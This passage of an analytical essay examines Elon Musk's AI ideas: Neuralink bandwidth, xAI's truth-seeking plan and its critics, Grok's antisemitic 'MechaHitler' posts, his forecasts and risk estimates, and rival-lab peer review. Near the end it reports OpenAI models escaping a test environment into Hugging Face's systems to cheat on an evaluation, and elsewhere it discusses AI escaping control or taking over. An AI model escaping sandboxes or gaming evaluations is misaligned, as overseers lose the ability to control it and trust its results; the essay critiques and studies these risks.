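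5. With a fast enough link, the AI would not separate from the person. If billions of people had one, the future would reflect "the sum of human will".

Musk supports the fourth step with an analogy. He says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system, yet spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. An even smarter AI layer might serve both in the same way.

But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and can't survive without each other, whereas an AI in a data centre can run without its user. Musk does not explain why a faster connection would make the AI loyal. A person could exchange data very quickly with an AI that had different goals, and the AI might then influence the person more than the person influenced it. Merging also does not remove the danger from the AI's owner, since a company that ran the third layer for billions of people would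 have more power over them than any company has now.

### Ten bits a second

Bostrom had doubted the value of brain implants in his 2014 book. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and a keyboard. The eye already sends the brain about ten million bits a second, so people are slowed down by making sense of data rather than taking it in. Making sense of data uses most of the brain, so engineers would have to replace nearly all of the brain to speed it up, which would amount to building an artificial general intelligence.

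This argument is mainly about input, whereas Musk complains mostly about output. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, addressed output directly in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They collected almost a century of measurements and concluded that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

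In the first example, an expert types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Small differences in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

Musk could argue that the typist's fingers are the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in information before they move. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In one record attempt, the inspection took 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Competitors spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which would be strange if thought were much faster than the hands.

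| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister call the feeling that we have far more thoughts than we can express "the Musk illusion". People could think about any of many things in the next second, so they feel as if they were thinking about all of them at once. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, and say that he "could just use a telephone".

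Someone who types 40 words a minute on a phone produces about 3 bits a second. An implant that matched an expert typist would triple that rate, and one that reached the highest rate in the table would be about fifteen times faster than the phone. These gains would be useful, but 50 bits a second is still not a high-bandwidth link, and a healthy person can already get much of the improvement by speaking.

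Other scientists accept the figure of 10 bits a second more readily than its implications for implants. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". But he and J. Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit does not seem to apply to the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). An implant that controlled a robotic arm might therefore need a much faster connection than one that wrote messages. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* also disputes that 10 bits a second captures everything, though the company sells brain implants and has an interest in the answer.

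Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, separates three things that people call bandwidth: how many signals an implant records, how much a computer can decode from them, and how much the person means to express. More electrodes record more signals, but they don't necessarily increase how much the person means to express. A decoder may detect a word that someone considered and rejected, so the user still has to confirm what they want to say, which takes time. Jiang adds that every existing measurement comes from people using their natural bodies. A faster stream of thought inside the brain is therefore possible, but nobody has shown that it exists.

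Even if Zheng and Meister are right, a slow link might not prevent people from controlling AI. A chief executive can direct a large company with a few sentences if the staff understand and carry them out. Whether a superintelligence would do the same depends on its goals, which a faster connection would not change.

Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, began its first human trial in early 2024, as Contrary Research reports. Such implants can already help people who are paralysed. Zheng and Meister cite one, from other researchers, that decodes attempted speech at 62 words a minute, which is half the speed of an expert typist but a great improvement for someone who cannot speak. In 2026 Neuralink's work with patients is still far from the merger Musk described, and Jiang still calls symbiosis the company's "vision". Musk told Axios in November 2018 that the merger would probably take "on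 the order of a decade", or until about 2028.

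## Building it at xAI: truth-seeking and forecasts

### Why Musk founded another AI laboratory

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop developing their most advanced systems for six months. On 12 July he announced his own laboratory, xAI, which would try to "understand the true nature of the universe". Pastis (2023), in *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.'*, contrasted the launch with the warning in the headline. Musk was still giving such warnings that day, when he described what he had told Chinese leaders about AI. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," he said, as Tangermann reported in *Elon Musk Warns Chinese Leaders That AI Could Take Over the Country*.

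Musk explained himself two days later in a public audio call on Twitter. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, quotes the call. "If I could press pause on AI or advanced AI digital superintelligence, I would," Musk said, but he did not think a pause was realistic. Fortune (2023) reports that he had therefore decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

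He gave the same reason in 2026 on *The Builders*, a podcast hosted by his biographer Walter Isaacson. In 虎嗅's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, he says that no individual can stop the race, so he could only watch or take part, and that by taking part he might at least be able to correct the models.

Some critics find this incoherent. In August 2026 Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it matters who builds it first if nobody can control it. Musk's position is consistent if whoever builds the AI first can shape its values, and if he can give it values that last after control ends, much as parents influence children who later stop obeying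 them.

His own history is a stronger objection, because xAI is the second laboratory he has founded for this reason. He co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google after falling out with its co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, that OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had ended up accelerating AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that he could "be sad about it or join the club", according to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). The same history could also have led him to conclude that another laboratory would accelerate AI further.

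In the same interview he went beyond saying that nobody could stop AI. He said he sometimes thought that if a stop button existed, "we probably shouldn't press it", since he expected AI to bring abundance for everyone. In 2023 he had said he would press pause if he could.

Musk also used the phrase in court on 29 April 2026, when he testified against OpenAI. He said "there's some value" in a laboratory that develops "digital superintelligence" being a non-profit, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026). A day earlier he had warned the court of a "Terminator outcome", as Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) reports. His own laboratory, xAI, belonged to a for-profit company that was preparing to sell shares. Musk complained that OpenAI had benefited from a charity's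 reputation and then switched to being for-profit, which xAI had not done. But he has not explained why xAI should not also be a non-profit, if that status makes such a laboratory safer.

### From xAI to SpaceXAI

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had bought X in March 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Musk justified the merger by predicting that within two or three years, orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Associated Press that he would be surprised if data centres moved to orbit, as Condon and O'Brien (2026) report in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*.

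A month later Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Nine of his 11 co-founders had left since 2024. The company had reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an agent that could do any office job (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*).

The rebuilt company caught up quickly. In August 2026 its Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and just below Anthropic's Fable 5 Max, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*. Musk predicted that the next version would "exceed all current models". OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and in December the best public models came from them and Google.

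SpaceX's share prospectus repeatedly describes xAI's mission as developing "truth-seeking artificial intelligence", according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Truth-seeking is also Musk's main proposal for making a superintelligence safe.

### Two arguments for a truth-seeking AI

The first argument, which Musk set out in July 2023, is about curiosity:

1. Developers can train an AI to be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking".
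2. Such an AI will want to understand the universe.
3. A universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them, just as "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars".
4. The AI will therefore preserve humanity.

Musk prefers this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also fears that a model trained to be good could flip into its opposite. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.

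The second argument is that developers should never force an AI to lie. Musk made it to the podcaster Peter Diamandis in March 2024, according to *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink (2024)* (2024). His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. As he told Isaacson, HAL has orders to take the crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and it can obey both by delivering them dead. Musk thinks a model trained to accept two contradictory claims could go mad in a similar way.

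### Would a curious AI keep people alive?

Alexander replied three days after the 2023 call. He liked the aim and shared Musk's unease about companies choosing an AI's morals, but he thought that the plan would not work, and that it would be bad if it did.

Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might lose interest once it had learned enough, or find it more efficient to scan everyone and study simulations. Musk's comparison with Mars shows only that people are more interesting than bare rock. The AI would preserve humanity only if it found people more interesting than anything else it could make from the same matter and energy.

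Bostrom's thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently is a problem for Musk's argument at the same step. Musk proposes a specific goal for AI, so he does not need to assume that intelligence makes it kind. But an AI could understand that humans are complex without wanting to preserve them. Knowing that an AI is interested in truth also doesn't tell us what else it wants. As *maximal curiousity is not useful* points out, people usually value truths for helping them achieve other goals, and accurate beliefs would help a hostile AI too.

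Alexander also doubted the first premise. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many goals produce the same behaviour in training. One AI might explore the jungle because its goal is to know where every atom in the solar system is. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that by destroying the solar system, since it would then know everything about what was left. Another might seek complexity and eventually replace people with random noise, which is more complex by some mathematical definitions.

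He would rather train AI to follow orders first. If an obedient AI starts to do harm, its owner can tell it to stop, whereas an AI trained only to be curious has no reason to obey. This is a good argument for the next few years, but it does not address the danger of an owner who gives harmful orders. It is also of little use to Musk, who does not believe anyone will be able to give orders to a superintelligence.

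The argument about lying has a different weakness. Musk Wiki quotes Musk on Rogan's podcast in February 2025, imagining an AI that considers misgendering the worst thing possible and kills everyone to prevent it. That AI has a terrible ranking of harms and takes it literally. It need not believe anything false about the world, so teaching it more facts would not help. HAL's problem is also conflicting orders rather than false beliefs. Musk may be right that training a model to deceive is dangerous, but his examples mostly show that a machine needs good goals, and choosing those requires the moral judgement he hoped to avoid.

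### Grok's record

On 8 July 2025 Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler" in numerous posts on X. xAI deleted many of the posts and said it would block hate speech before Grok published it, as Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. On 9 July Musk presented Grok 4 as "the smartest AI in the world".

xAI had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, argues that the plan failed because nobody knows how to give an AI exact desires. Musk himself called Grok "too eager to please and be manipulated". Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI had to tell it not to look up his opinions on controversial subjects.

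Grok was not truly truth-seeking, so the episode does not refute Musk's claim that a truly truth-seeking AI would be safe. But it counts heavily against his first premise. If xAI could not get a chatbot to distinguish a substantiated claim from an antisemitic slur, it had little reason to trust the same methods to set the goals of a superintelligence. The episode also weakens Musk's case against moral training. In 2023 Alexander noted that OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and that he had never seen it start praising Hitler.

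Musk proposed training new versions of Grok on cleaner data as a remedy. He told Isaacson in 2026 that a superintelligence might also absorb the idea of conflict from stories in which AI destroys humanity, and he wanted more hopeful ones. Both suggestions are reasonable, but someone has to decide what counts as contamination and which stories are hopeful, so the developer's values still shape the model through the choice of data.

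### The forecasts

Musk gave dates for both of his thresholds at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, as Umeh (2026) reports in *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026*. His main forecasts since 2024 are:

| When and where | Smarter than any one human | Smarter than all humans combined | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, interview with Nicolai Tangen | Around the end of 2025 | Within five years, so by spring 2029 | Morris |
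| December 2024, post on X | By the end of 2025 | Perhaps 2027 or 2028, almost certainly by 2030 | Musk's post |
| February 2025, Rogan | 2026 or 2027 | Around 2029 or 2030 | Musk Wiki |
| June 2025, Y Combinator | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | — | Musk's talk |
| January 2026, Davos | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 2030 or 2031 | Umeh |
| July 2026, The Economist | — | Around 2031 | *Elon Musk on AI* |

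According to Morris, before 2024 Musk had expected "full" AGI only in 2029, so he first brought his forecast forward by about four years. He has since moved the date for AI surpassing any one human from the end of 2025 to 2027 at the latest. Seven months after promising it "for sure" by 2026, he pushed the date back a year.

In a little over two years, Musk has pushed back his date for AI passing all humans by about two years. He said it was at most five years away in April 2024 and about five years away in July 2026. In his December 2024 post, he also gave almost no chance of it coming after 2030, but 13 months later he named 2031 as a possibility.

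One reason his forecasts slipped may be his estimate of how fast computing power grows. In his March 2024 interview with Diamandis, he based his forecast on AI computing power growing about a hundredfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over two years. Li's estimate for the raw computing power of the world's AI chips implies about sevenfold growth over the same period.

### Is AI smarter than any human yet?

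AI does not yet meet Musk's strict Y Combinator definition of digital superintelligence, since the best models still guess too often at facts they do not know. The deadline he gave there expires at the end of December 2026. In July, he told Minton Beddoes that in about five years there "really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", apart perhaps from being human, which implies that he does not think AI has met his definition yet.

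AI has arguably crossed the threshold under the looser wording of April 2024, which concerns overall ability, because no individual has the range of the best models. If so, it crossed about a year later than Musk first predicted, but within the period he gave Rogan. The answer depends on how much weight to give range compared with reliability. Someone who values a colleague for knowing when to ask for help could reasonably say that AI has not crossed it.

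Musk seems to favour the looser reading. On 22 July 2026, he replied to a summary of recent AI advances with "We are in the Singularity." The term usually means the point when AI surpasses people and drives change too fast for them to predict or control.

### The chance of annihilation

Musk told Diamandis in March 2024 that the risk of catastrophe was 10% to 20%, agreeing with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On Rogan's show in February 2025, he put the chance of annihilation at 20% and said the result would be "either super awesome or super bad." He has not said how he arrived at these figures, so they are best treated as a measure of how worried he is.

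The July 2026 transcript shows that Minton Beddoes supplied the range, though some reports say Musk repeated it. He answered only that the risk was "not zero". When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. She then asked whether he would board one of his rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he replied. This is a weak excuse for accepting the risk, because a passenger can stay off a rocket and the head of a leading laboratory has more influence over AI than almost anyone else.

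He said in the same interview that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, since it was "hard to imagine that the chimpanzees would be in charge". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that his decision to "look on the bright side" conveniently serves his interests.

Musk also used a comparison with chimpanzees to reassure people. On *The Builders*, which Isaacson recorded on 6 August and released on 20 October, he said that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling us, just as people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). Chimpanzees have, however, lost some of their forest to people. In 2018 Musk had used a similar comparison as a warning.

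### Rival laboratories as reviewers

Musk's main safety proposal of 2026 is for laboratories to inspect one another's work. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. Each would give its rivals a week or two with a new model before release. The government would act only if a company failed to deal with a problem that others had flagged. Musk also wanted Chinese laboratories to take part and to report risks to both Washington and Beijing.

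The proposal builds on one from Demis Hassabis, who wanted the US government to set up a body through which the industry would test its own models. It reverses much of what Musk asked for in 2018, when he wanted a public body to supervise the companies. He now says officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is safe to release.

Rivals do have that knowledge, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate any they find, and they all benefit if the industry moves fast. A company may not want to show competitors its best model even for a week. Six large companies already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not share unreleased models. xAI had not joined the forum when Musk made his proposal.

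The review would also come too late to prevent an accident during earlier tests, because rivals would see a model only a week or two before release. The day after The Economist recorded the interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated testing environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. To prevent such an accident, rivals would need access while the developer is still training and testing the model.

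### December 2026

Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) reports that Musk was the first guest on *God Coded*, a Tablet Studios podcast, on 1 December. Two months after his approving remark about humans as a bootloader, he resisted the idea that they are nothing more. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he reasoned that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable over the long term, whereas humans have already proved that they can survive on Earth. He therefore wants to keep people as a backup for civilisation, even if they are only a "tribe of chimpanzees" compared with the machines. He again said that the chance of a superintelligence killing everyone, or almost everyone, was not zero.

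This gives a superintelligence a more practical reason to preserve humanity than curiosity does, but only as long as it needs a backup. Musk also suggested a different goal for AI, which is to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, according to 虎嗅's summary in its translation of the interview. Such an AI would have to decide how much one person's freedom counts against another's. In 2023 he had rejected moral goals of this kind because someone would have to choose whose morality to use.
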